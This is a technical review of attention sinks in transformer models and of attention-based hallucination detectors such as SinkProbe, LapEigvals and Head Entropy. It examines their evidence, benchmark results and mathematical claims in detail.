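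A head doesn't need a sink if its attention weights don't have to sum to one. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and divides the others by the number of tokens so far, not counting the BOS token. A head can then give every token a weight of zero. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU head that solves the task perfectly without putting any weight on the BOS token, and the ReLU models he trained had no sinks either. This is strong evidence that the softmax rule causes the sinks in this task.

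But the theorem shows only that a head which must do nothing has to use the sink, so attention to the sink doesn't prove that a head is doing nothing. The trigger can also be anything the head responds to. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama-2-7B, documented by Guo and colleagues in 2024, that attends to a variety of tokens in computer code but almost exclusively to the first token in Wikipedia text. If this head attends to the sink when the model answers a question about a library, we can infer that the prompt isn't code.

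### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that large models benefit from having many heads that do little. Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes their vectors hard to tell apart. If two tokens are represented by the numbers 0 and 10, and each layer moves both halfway towards their average, the gap between them is 5 after one layer and 0.3 after five. If a sink receives 90% of the attention, so that each layer moves them only 5% of the way, the gap after five layers is still 7.7.

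They also derive an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's vector in the last layer. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each path the change could take through the layers, then add up the products. A sink lowers the weights on the paths between other tokens. Deeper models and longer texts have more paths, so they should need stronger sinks.

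Several of their results fit this account. Changing one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", had effects that spread much further through the model when they had removed the BOS token. They also trained small models with different context lengths on the same total amount of text. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128 tokens at a time and far more common in those trained on 2,048, although the models had similar losses (prediction errors). Strong sinks are also more common in larger Llama 3.1 models. They appear in 73% of heads in the 70B model, a higher share than in the 8B model and a lower share than in the 405B model.

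The context-length experiment is the most convincing of these, because removing the BOS token gives Gemma a kind of input it may rarely have seen in training, and the Llama models differ in more than depth. If the account is right, much of a model's sink mass reflects its depth and the texts it was trained on, and would be high whether or not the prompt contained the answer.

### Sinks as storage

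The third account is that a sink holds useful information, which other positions collect by attending to it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call this "broadcast", because one token supplies the same vector to many positions. They trained a two-layer model on a task that required adding information from one selected token to every position. The model learned to make that token a sink, and the token's value vector was about as long as those of other tokens.

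In a language model, the BOS token can't store anything about the prompt, because the mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) found that its vector hardly varied between inputs in two vision-language models. The BOS token could still supply a constant that many heads use. A sink could hold "1974" only if it were at a later position, such as a line break after the passage about the library.

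### What separates the accounts

Sink mass alone cannot distinguish a no-op from a broadcast. In the example above, a head with 0.95 of its weight on the BOS token has an output of length at most 0.195. If the BOS token's value vector had length 2 instead of 0.1, the output would have length at least 1.8 with the same attention weights.

Fesser and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. If a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its weight, the longest value vector in the text has length V, and the output has a length of at most δ, then:

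length of the sink's value vector ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, V = 2 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.21. A strong sink with a long value vector therefore cannot be a no-op. If the head is broadcasting, it should also add nearly the same vector at every position, apart from differences in scale.

Fesser and colleagues applied both checks to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2-G, the sinks fell into two groups. One group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. The other, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector everywhere. They then changed the sinks in pretrained models and measured the effect on the final vectors of the image patches:

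| Change to the sink | Effect on a no-op sink | Effect on a broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value vector to zero | Little | Large |
| Use the sink's value vector from another image | Little | Much smaller than with an ordinary token's value vector |
| Use an ordinary token's value vector | Large | Large |
| Remove the attention to it | Large | Large |

The second row is unexpected under the storage account, because if the broadcast sinks stored facts about a particular image, swapping in a value vector from another image should have been disruptive. Most of what they supplied seems to have been the same for every image, so even these sinks look more like they supply constants than store information.

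These experiments give clear evidence that two kinds of sink exist in vision transformers. Language models could differ because their masks block attention to later tokens, but the same checks would work on them. If SinkProbe, the detector by Binkowski and colleagues, relied on sinks with long value vectors, it would not be detecting idle heads.

The checks can't distinguish the no-op account from the over-mixing account, and the two are compatible because a head that does nothing also does no mixing. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe the sink as a way to build an approximate no-op. The two accounts differ on why it helps a model to have so many heads that do nothing.

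### Does high sink mass mean that a head is idle?

To conclude from a head's high sink mass that an answer has no evidence behind it, we would need all of the following to be true:

1. The head adds almost nothing.
2. It adds almost nothing because whatever it responds to is absent.
3. What it responds to is evidence for the answer.
4. No other head found that evidence, and neither did this head at an earlier position.
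5. The model did not recall the answer from training.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, provide the best test of the first condition. They compared twelve ways to identify idle heads in 14 models. One was average attention to the first token, and others used the length of value vectors or of the head's output. For each question in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, they set the outputs of the heads that looked idle to zero. They then found the largest share of heads that they could switch off while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The table shows this share for some of the models:

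| Model | Selected by attention to first token | Selected by best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The right-hand column has an advantage because it shows the best of eleven scores for each model. But one of those scores, the average length of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer, ranked among the top three in 13 of the 14 models.

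When first-token attention is used to find idle heads, it misses those that spread their attention over several tokens with short value vectors, and it also selects heads that matter. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off even 1% of the heads, chosen by first-token attention, would have lowered accuracy by more than the limit. The exceptions are Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B, where first-token attention did slightly better than any other score.

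Sink attention also varies between tasks. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a cutoff of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Part of this difference may come from prompt length, because short texts inflate the sink score and the PIQA prompts lacked the five worked examples included in the MMLU prompts. The cutoff for output length differed much less, at 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA. Comparing sink attention between prompts with and without a passage would have the same problem, because removing the passage also shortens the prompt.

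### Does an idle head mean that evidence is missing?

Even a truly idle head may be idle for reasons unrelated to evidence. Oskin recorded attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B while the model read passages from four novels, and found that 60% of it went to sinks. He defined sinks broadly, including line breaks, the first 64 tokens and any token that took more than 5% of the attention in a passage. Still, nobody had asked the model a question, so no evidence could have been missing.

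Oskin's figures also show that few heads are idle all the time. The median head put at least 90% of its attention on sinks at 3.8% of positions, and a quarter of the heads did so at more than 22.6%. This is encouraging for detection, because a head that was always idle could carry no information about a particular answer. But the heads presumably have many different triggers, only some of which relate to the question.

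Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* that attention to the BOS token is concentrated in deeper layers. They hypothesize that heads there are idle because they become redundant once the model has settled on an interpretation of the text. If they are right, high sink mass in a late layer could mean that the model has already found the answer, which is almost the opposite of missing evidence. They did not test this directly, but the possibility makes it hard to predict whether high sink mass would indicate a supported answer or a guess.

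The fourth condition is also hard to meet, because a single head might be enough to copy the date from the passage. If that head's sink mass falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the other 1,023 heads stay the same, the average sink mass falls by less than 0.001, so an average over all heads would hide the change.

The model may also have read the evidence before it reached the answer position. Oskin hid several codes of the same form in a long text and asked for one of them. The model read the code available when it processed the key word of the question. When he supplied the right passage later, the model did not use it until it had processed the question again. Attention rows recorded only at the answer position could miss this earlier step. His experiments involve competing passages at long distances, so this may matter less for a short prompt with a single passage.

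Finally, a model that recalls the library's opening date from training does not need a passage, so heads that attend to dates in the prompt might be as idle as they are during a guess. The two cases may still differ, because recall may involve some attention to other tokens, such as the library's name. None of these experiments on sinks compares recalled facts with guesses, so we don't know whether sink mass can distinguish them.

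A narrower version of the inference is reasonable. Suppose we know that a head copies dates from passages and that its output is close to zero when it attends to the sink. If it attends to the sink at every position from the question onwards, it probably did not supply the date from the passage. To conclude this, a researcher has to know the head's function and measure its output as well as its attention. The researcher would also be wise to keep the prompt the same length, for instance by replacing the passage with an irrelevant one of equal length.

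### Do sinks cause errors?

Sinks might do more than accompany errors. If attention to the sink draws weight away from evidence, reducing it should make answers more accurate.

The most drastic way to reduce attention to the sink is to remove the BOS token. Barbero and colleagues trained small models in several ways and tested them with and without this token. One model always had the BOS token in first position during training. Removing it cut the share of heads with a sink from 91% to nearly zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In another model, the BOS token marked the start of each document and tokens could attend only within their own document. Removing the token from that model cut the share from 83% to 50% but barely changed the loss (2.67 to 2.68). Neither model predicted text better with fewer sinks, and the first had clearly come to depend on them.

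Three other methods leave the token in place and change how the model uses it. ZeroTuning multiplies each head's attention to the first token by a chosen factor. SinkTrack adds information about the prompt to the first token's vector. BOS Summary, by Zhu and colleagues, removes the attention mask for the BOS token in one layer while the model processes the prompt. The BOS token can then attend to the whole prompt, and later tokens can get the resulting information by attending to the BOS token.

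Zhu and colleagues compared all three, with the same instruction to think step by step. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on four benchmarks of each kind:

| Model | Questions | Instruction alone | ZeroTuning | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 56.20 | 56.80 | 57.26 | 60.86 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Text | 68.03 | 69.34 | 69.19 | 70.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Images | 72.69 | 71.49 | 71.23 | 73.88 |
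| Gemma-3-4B | Images | 66.96 | 65.56 | 65.83 | 68.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Images | 72.62 | 73.98 | 73.86 | 74.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Images | 77.26 | 74.82 | 74.62 | 78.62 |

ZeroTuning is the most direct test of whether too much sink attention causes errors, and it raised the average in three cases and lowered it in the other three. Zhu and colleagues picked the factor for each model and benchmark from five values between 0.5 and 1.5, using a tenth of the questions. Since some of these values increase attention to the first token, a better score does not show that less sink attention helps. A factor of 1 should leave the model unchanged, so the drop of more than two points for Qwen3-VL-8B probably comes from a poor choice of factor or some other difference in the set-up. The results also come from reruns by the developers of a competing method, who tuned ZeroTuning but used SinkTrack with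 its published settings.

BOS Summary improved the average in all six cases, but not in proportion to the change in sink attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention to the BOS token fell by 2 percentage points, and the score was 3.60 points above the best competing method. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell by 52 percentage points, and the lead was 1.36 points. If excess sink attention had been the main cause of errors, we would expect the larger fall to bring the larger gain. The information that the BOS token gained from the prompt may matter more, although Zhu and colleagues say that their measurements do not separate the two effects.

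Some of Llama-3.1-8B's gain from BOS Summary came from undoing harm done by the instruction to think step by step. About 60% of the improvement over the instruction alone came from two reading tasks, RACE and QuAC, where the instruction had made the model do worse than it did with a plain prompt. BOS Summary reversed much of that loss, but the plain prompt still did better on QuAC (51.6 against 48.7). Some evidence also suggests that the method does not help everywhere. According to Zhu and colleagues, the team behind OutRo, a related method, found that lifting the mask on sinks brought only marginal gains on questions about video and sound.

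It would help to repeat the experiment with a BOS vector from a different prompt, much as Fesser and colleagues swapped value vectors between images. If the improvement disappeared while attention to the BOS token stayed low, the information in the BOS token would probably be the cause.

Sok and colleagues disabled one attention head at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed when the disabled head had a high BOS sink score, but sometimes fell when the score was low. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, however, disabling a head with a high score also sometimes reduced accuracy.

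They then removed many heads at once, starting with those that had the highest sink scores and sparing the first and last layers. The accuracy figures are averages over eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and the perplexity figures are for ordinary text:

| Model | Pruning ratio | Accuracy before → after | Perplexity before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 → 0.641 | 10.2 → 11.3 |
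| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 → 0.643 | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 → 0.694 | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 → 0.631 | 7.7 → 20.6 |

At the lower ratio, the models lost very little accuracy, so many of the heads with strong sinks aren't needed for questions like these. But at 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity nearly tripled and its MMLU accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.524, so some of the removed heads must have been useful.

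Pruning these heads did not raise accuracy in any of the four models, which is evidence against the idea that they push the model towards wrong answers. But pruning cannot show whether their inactivity causes errors. If a head should have attended to the passage but attended to the sink instead, its output was already close to zero, so removing it changes almost nothing.

To test that, a researcher would have to take questions the model got wrong, force a head to attend to the relevant words in the passage, and check whether the answer improved. Oskin forced attention in Mistral-7B away from the sink, but only towards recent tokens in general, and measured how well the model predicted text. Ran-Milo expects blunt interventions of this kind to backfire, because the model may lose its ability to do nothing or recreate the sink in another position, head or layer.

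The evidence so far gives little reason to think that sinks are a major cause of wrong answers. But a detector could still use sink attention if that attention consistently rose or fell when the model was about to make a mistake, whatever the cause.

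## Does attention to sink tokens predict wrong answers?

Most of the evidence that sink attention predicts wrong answers comes from SinkProbe, the detector by Binkowski and colleagues. In tests on four models, its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.90, well above chance. But SinkProbe learns from labelled answers how much weight to give each head, and the published results don't show whether wrong answers come with more sink attention or less.

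### How SinkProbe turns attention into a risk score

SinkProbe uses the attention rows for the whole text, prompt and answer together. Suppose a text has three tokens, and one head has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). A token's sink score is the average weight it receives from itself and later positions:

- First token: (1 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.833
- Second token: (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15
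- Third token: 0.2 / 1 = 0.2

The formula in the SinkProbe paper divides by T − i for token i of T, but the divisor should be T − i + 1 if the first token is number 1. Dividing by T − i would give the first token an impossible average of 1.25 and divide by zero at the last token. This looks like a numbering error, because T − i is correct if the first token is number 0.

SinkProbe keeps the k largest scores from each head, so with k = 2 this head contributes 0.833 and 0.2. With k = 10, joining the scores from all heads gives 6,720 numbers per answer for Llama-3.2-3B and 12,800 for Mistral-Nemo. The logistic regression learns one coefficient for each number.

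A high score does not always indicate a sink. In the example, the third token ranks second only because it attends to itself and there is no later token yet to attend to it. Near the end of an answer, an ordinary word can make the list because of just one or two rows.

The BOS token has the opposite problem. Its sink score averages over every position, so a short answer barely changes it. If the prompt has 95 tokens and the answer has five, raising the BOS token's share of attention from 0.8 to 0.9 at all five answer positions raises the score by only 0.005. In tests with short answers, the score therefore mostly reflects how the model processed the question. It may identify hard questions rather than guessed answers, as the probes of Ashuach and colleagues seemed to do.

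### How accurate is it?

Binkowski and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5 (about 4 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion). Five of the seven datasets contain mainly factual questions, and the other two, GSM8K and UMWP, contain math word problems. GPT-4.1 judged the answers against references, except on GSM8K, where a program checked them. The share of wrong answers ranged from 12% for Phi-3.5 on GSM8K to 82% for Llama-3.2-3B on SQuADv2.

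They discarded answers that were too long or that the judge could not verify, for example because the model gave no explicit answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEvalQA, this removed about a quarter of the responses. The results therefore provide little evidence about responses that avoid giving an answer.

The table shows the AUROC for the smallest and largest models, averaged over five folds, with the standard deviation across folds for SinkProbe. "Best other" is the highest average among six other methods that use attention:

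| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B: SinkProbe | Llama-3.2-3B: best other | Mistral-Nemo: SinkProbe | Mistral-Nemo: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEvalQA | 0.847 ± 0.008 | 0.846 | 0.849 ± 0.008 | 0.837 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 ± 0.017 | 0.827 | 0.878 ± 0.008 | 0.866 |
| NQ-Open | 0.758 ± 0.016 | 0.754 | 0.787 ± 0.026 | 0.782 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.769 ± 0.010 | 0.765 | 0.790 ± 0.011 | 0.783 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.785 ± 0.059 | 0.771 | 0.821 ± 0.052 | 0.811 |
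| GSM8K | 0.845 ± 0.017 | 0.835 | 0.811 ± 0.036 | 0.841 |
| UMWP | 0.757 ± 0.017 | 0.809 | 0.876 ± 0.011 | 0.866 |

Across all four models, SinkProbe had the highest average in 23 of the 28 pairings of model and dataset. The median lead in those 23 was only about 0.009, and in at least 15 of them the lead was smaller than SinkProbe's standard deviation. The leads could still be real. Every method used the same folds, so a fold-by-fold comparison might show a consistent advantage, but Binkowski and colleagues do not report that comparison.

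They also tried nine values of k and reported the best one for each pairing. This favours SinkProbe over methods such as Lookback Lens, which compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer and has no k to choose. The results are good evidence that sink scores predict correctness about as well as other attention features, but only weak evidence that they predict it better.

### Do the tests include guesses?

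UMWP comes closest to a test of guessing. Half of its 5,200 problems have a definite answer, and annotators altered the other half so that they don't. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) built the dataset from four existing sets of mostly school-level problems and describe it in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*. Binkowski and colleagues mistakenly describe the problems as university-level.

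Nearly half of the unanswerable problems have ambiguous information, such as "some emails" in place of a number, and about a third lack a necessary fact. The rest have unrealistic conditions, a question about something not mentioned elsewhere in the problem, or no question. In one example, Samanta has 8 more points than Mark, Mark has 50% more than Eric, and the model must give the total for all three. Without a score for any of them, a specific number is a guess. A good response would point out the missing information or express the total in terms of Eric's score.

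This would make UMWP very useful for separating guesses from supported answers, but the published AUROC combines both halves. Llama-3.1-8B gave 5,145 valid answers, of which only 797 counted as wrong. Even if all 797 were responses to unanswerable problems, more than 1,700 other responses to them must have counted as right, presumably because the model noticed that something was missing. A probe could therefore do well partly by separating responses that say something is missing from responses that give a number, which anyone could do by reading them.

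The wrong answers may also mix arithmetic mistakes on answerable problems with invented numbers for unanswerable ones. Comparing only the invented numbers with correct numbers for answerable problems would be more informative. This could be done with the existing problems by analyzing the two groups separately.

SQuADv2 is a reading test with a passage for each question, but the models probably answered without the passages. The paper's list of datasets labels the version used as "nocontext", and the models got 76–82% of the questions wrong. Without the passages, these results would be about recall and guessing, and could not show whether SinkProbe detects reliance on a passage.

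### How much of the signal comes from the BOS token?

In Llama-3.2-3B, the token with the highest sink score was almost always in the prompt, as we would expect if it was usually the BOS token. The second-highest was mostly in the prompt too. From the third rank onwards, more of the tokens came from the answer, especially on GSM8K. Binkowski and colleagues also found that the tokens that most often had high scores were mainly special markers such as the BOS token, spaces, punctuation and answer-format markers, for both right and wrong answers.

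Setting k to 1 is a rough test of the BOS token alone. Binkowski and colleagues write that the leading sink already provides a strong signal, but they only plot the k = 1 result and don't report its AUROC. Performance rose markedly between k = 2 and k = 5, and a k below 10 was often enough to come close to the best result. So the BOS token seems to carry some of the signal, and the next few tokens add to it.

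The best k was never 1 in any of the 28 pairings. It was 25 or more in 25 of them. In the other three, it was 2 or 3, and another method outperformed SinkProbe. Those three pairings had only 805 to 1,297 answers each, which may explain why a small k worked best. With k = 100, Llama-3.1-8B would produce 102,400 numbers per answer, far more than a probe can reliably learn to weight from so few examples.

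An older method provides a further clue because it mostly ignores the BOS token. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) treated each head's attention as a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as the strengths of the links between them. They suspected that hallucinations arise from bottlenecks in the flow of information, so they used the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that is a standard tool for finding bottlenecks. Their method, LapEigvals, trains a probe on the Laplacian's largest eigenvalues.

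The Laplacian is D − A. Here A is the matrix of attention rows, and D has the average attention that each token receives on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because no token can attend to a later one, every entry above the diagonal is zero. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are simply its diagonal entries:

eigenvalue(i) = sink score(i) − a(i, i)

In other words, each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. Binkowski and colleagues point out this connection in the SinkProbe paper. For the three-token example, the values are:

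| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink score | 0.833 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Attention to itself | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Eigenvalue | −0.167 | −0.05 | 0 |

Subtracting self-attention from the sink score changes how the tokens rank. The first token's self-attention is always 1, so its eigenvalue can never be above zero, however strong a sink it is. A later token with a sink score of 0.3 and a self-attention of 0.1 has an eigenvalue of 0.2 and ranks above it. The first token's eigenvalue also can't be much higher than the average of the others, so a short list of the largest eigenvalues will usually exclude it.

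LapEigvals still works fairly well. In the SinkProbe experiments, its AUROC was typically about 0.02 lower than SinkProbe's, and it also nearly reached its best performance with k below 10. Binkowski and colleagues found in 2025 that the five largest eigenvalues per head did at least as well on TriviaQA as the 100 largest self-attention weights. So a detector doesn't seem to need the BOS score itself. But because attention weights sum to one, the other tokens' scores contain some indirect information about the BOS token's share.

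### Which sinks does the probe rely on?

Binkowski and colleagues trained a second version of SinkProbe with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. On four of the datasets, this version kept 38 to 228 of the 6,720 sink scores from Llama-3.2-3B and 82 to 510 of the 12,800 from Mistral-Nemo, or about 1–4%. It performed comparably to the full version. The middle and final layers mattered most.

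The other heads may still carry signal, because when several heads carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others. SHAP, another measure of importance, spread importance over more heads, although the top heads under the two methods largely overlapped. In the 2025 experiments, a probe that used all layers consistently did better than one that used only the best layer. Binkowski and colleagues also found a statistically significant difference in eigenvalues between right and wrong answers in 91% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads on TriviaQA. Even tiny differences can be significant with thousands of answers, but the signal does seem to be widespread and redundant.

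More surprisingly, the SinkProbe paper claims that its probe relies mainly on sinks with long value vectors. If so, the probe is not detecting idle heads, because under the no-op account their sinks have short value vectors.

The evidence for this claim is indirect. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and NQ-Open, Binkowski and colleagues measured the length of the attention output for tokens the probe treated as important, and compared wrong answers with right ones in each layer. Both the differences in length and the probe's coefficients peaked in the middle layers, though the two diverged in some other layers. Binkowski and colleagues say this does not establish a causal link.

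The measurement also has a problem, because an output's length depends on both attention weights and value vectors. In the toy example from the first section, the head's output grew about fourfold in length when the BOS token's weight fell, although no value vector changed. Longer outputs on wrong answers could therefore mean that heads attend less to an ordinary no-op sink.

The claim and the no-op account could both be right if they apply to different tokens. The BOS token might have a short value vector, while the later sinks that improve the probe have longer ones. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* reports that in 11 model families, weaker sinks appear mainly in the middle layers. The probe's coefficients are also large in those layers.

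However, that study also gives a reason to doubt this explanation. It found that feed-forward steps in the middle layers create secondary sinks by giving tokens vectors that point in the same direction as the main sink's. Models normally rescale vectors to a standard size before computing values, so vectors with the same direction should produce similar values. If the main sink's value vector is short, the secondary sinks' should be too. Measuring the value vectors of the tokens that the sparse probe selects would settle the question fairly directly.

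### Is more sink attention a warning sign?

A trained probe can link high sink attention to wrong answers in one head and to correct answers in another. In SinkProbe, a higher sink score raises the predicted risk of error if its coefficient is positive and lowers it if the coefficient is negative. But Binkowski and colleagues report only the absolute sizes of the coefficients, added up by layer, so the direction of each head's effect is unknown.

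In their plain-language summary for the ICML 2026 conference, Binkowski and colleagues go further, writing that attention gets trapped on specific words right before a model hallucinates. The published experiments don't test this timing, because the sink scores average over the whole text, including the text after the error. The experiments also don't establish the direction of any causal link.

Even the signs of the coefficients could be misleading. If two heads' sink scores nearly always rise and fall together, a probe may give one head a coefficient of 3 and the other −2, although both have higher sink scores on wrong answers. Comparing each head's average sink score on right and wrong answers would be more informative.

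*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) proposed an earlier detector that has no training to work out the direction. Its "attention score" is the average logarithm of each token's attention to itself. In the three-token example, the score is (log 1 + log 0.2 + log 0.2) / 3, or −1.07. If the last row changes to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so that 0.1 of the attention moves from the last token to the sink, the score falls to −1.30.

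Binkowski and colleagues argue that the score therefore depends on sinks, but the two are only loosely related. The score would fall just as far if the last token gave that 0.1 to the second token instead. It would also fall if a head shifted the last token's attention from itself to "1974" in the passage in order to copy it. If the sink's extra weight came from the second token, the score would not change.

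Sriramanan and colleagues had three models read the same passages, some containing false statements. The attention score reached an AUROC of 0.68–0.72 in each model's best layer, compared with 0.53–0.54 for perplexity, but it varied widely between layers. On news summaries, the score's AUROC was only 0.54 when Llama-2-7B had written the summary itself, and 0.55–0.64 when other models had. For text written by another model, the score measures how the reading model responds, so it can't directly show whether the model that wrote it was guessing.

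In 2025, Binkowski and colleagues tested the score on three models and six datasets, and its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.59, close to chance. In the SinkProbe experiments, it was between 0.64 and 0.77. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, it was 0.532 in the first paper and 0.678 in the second. The 2025 tests sampled words more randomly and used a different model to judge the answers, which may account for some of the gap.

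When Binkowski and colleagues trained a probe on each head's average separately instead of adding the averages up, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA rose from 0.532 to 0.842. The individual heads therefore contained a signal, but their total was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. In some heads, tokens may attend to themselves more on wrong answers and in others less, or most heads may add noise.

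Accounts also conflict on whether high or low attention scores indicate hallucination. A diagram by Sriramanan and colleagues appears to flag passages with high scores as hallucinated, but Binkowski and colleagues describe the original finding as lower scores for hallucinated text. If extra sink attention comes at the expense of self-attention, the diagram would suggest less sink attention during hallucination, and Binkowski and colleagues' description would suggest more.

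Other studies provide only indirect evidence. Matys and colleagues found that text models mostly attended more to the source passage when their output was faithful to it. That leaves less attention for the other tokens combined, which include the sink, the question and the answer so far. Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025) report that most hallucinations in models that process images are closely linked to a pattern of many sinks among the image tokens in early layers and few in deep layers. Those sinks represent parts of the image, so the result may not apply to the BOS token in a text model.

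## Does the pattern of attention within single heads predict correctness?

SinkProbe measures how much attention tokens receive, while other detectors measure how each head distributes its attention from a given position. Head Entropy and a related method by van Dijk measure how widely a head spreads its attention, and RAUQ uses only the attention weight on the previous token. All predict correctness better than chance, but it is unclear whether attention is more or less concentrated when a model is wrong.

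### Head Entropy

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, measure the spread of an attention row p over n tokens with its 2-Rényi entropy:

H₂(p) = −log(p(1)² + p(2)² + … + p(n)²)

Like the Shannon entropy used in earlier sections, H₂ ranges from 0 to log n. Squaring the weights makes large ones dominate the sum, so small weights scattered over many tokens affect H₂ less than they affect Shannon entropy. For the row (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), H₂ is 0.65 nats and the Shannon entropy is 0.94 nats.

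For each head, Head Entropy averages H₂ over all the tokens in one part of the text, such as the question or the answer. This gives 1,024 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse logistic regression, like the one in the second version of SinkProbe, uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is correct.

Ostmeier and colleagues base their choice of H₂ on how models learn. A training step changes a head's attention scores by an amount that depends on the Jacobian of the softmax, a matrix of how much each weight changes when each score changes. They argue that a row with a large Jacobian is unstable, and that training tends to replace such rows with more concentrated ones. A widely spread row would then suggest that the model is handling something it did not learn well. They report that entropy fell during the training of OLMo2-1B, as the argument predicts, but they present the argument as motivation,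 not as a guarantee.

The mathematics needs a correction. Ostmeier and colleagues write that the Schatten-2 norm of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is exactly the 2-Rényi entropy. In fact, it is the trace norm that rises steadily with H₂:

trace norm = 1 − (p(1)² + … + p(n)²) = 1 − exp(−H₂)

The Schatten-2 norm, by contrast, is 0.5 when attention is split evenly between two tokens but only 0.10 when it is split evenly among 100. By that measure, very widely spread rows are quite stable. The argument therefore works only if the trace norm is the right measure of stability, which the paper does not show.

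A stable attention row also isn't necessarily useful. A head with 0.99 of its weight on the wrong date has the same Jacobian norm as one with 0.99 on the right date or on the BOS token. The decline in entropy during the training of OLMo2-1B is weak evidence that heads learned where to find answers, because stronger sinks would also have lowered the entropy.

### How well does Head Entropy work?

Ostmeier and colleagues tested five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on three datasets. TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions without a passage. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several passages, with prompts of about 1,240 tokens, and MedMCQA has medical questions with four options. They trained a separate probe for each model and dataset on 50,000 examples, and evaluated it on between 4,183 and 17,944 others. The table compares the average AUROC with that of Lookback Lens,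 which uses the location of the attention:

| Model | Head Entropy | Lookback Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B (without HotpotQA) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The spread of attention is therefore about as informative as its location when a probe is tested on the dataset it was trained on. The averages don't show how much the models differed on MedMCQA, where the AUROC was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B but 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two models were closer on TriviaQA (0.92 and 0.94) and HotpotQA (0.85 and 0.87).

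Some of this performance may come from recognising answers that are too long. The main results count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The HotpotQA prompt specified one to five words, but the two Llama models wrote 48 tokens on average. A long answer will usually fail an exact match even if it contains the right name, and a probe might detect the length from the attention rows. A second set of labels, based on word overlap with the reference, also penalises long answers. It would have been useful for Ostmeier and colleagues to compare Head Entropy with a detector that uses only answer length, but they did not.

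The results for Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA also suggest that Head Entropy detects more than guessing. The model got 29% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. If it knew about 5% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, even a perfect detector of known answers would have an AUROC of only about 0.59, because most of the right answers would be lucky guesses. But Head Entropy's average AUROC of 0.90 over three datasets means that it scored at least 0.68 on MedMCQA. The probe must have picked up something else, such as a formatting problem or a systematic mistake.

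### Divergence from uniform attention

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, a student workshop paper by van Dijk for the ACL 2026 conference, compares each attention row with one that gives all n tokens the same weight. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which simplifies because every uniform weight is 1/n:

divergence = p(1) log(p(1) / (1/n)) + … + p(n) log(p(n) / (1/n)) = log n − Shannon entropy(p)

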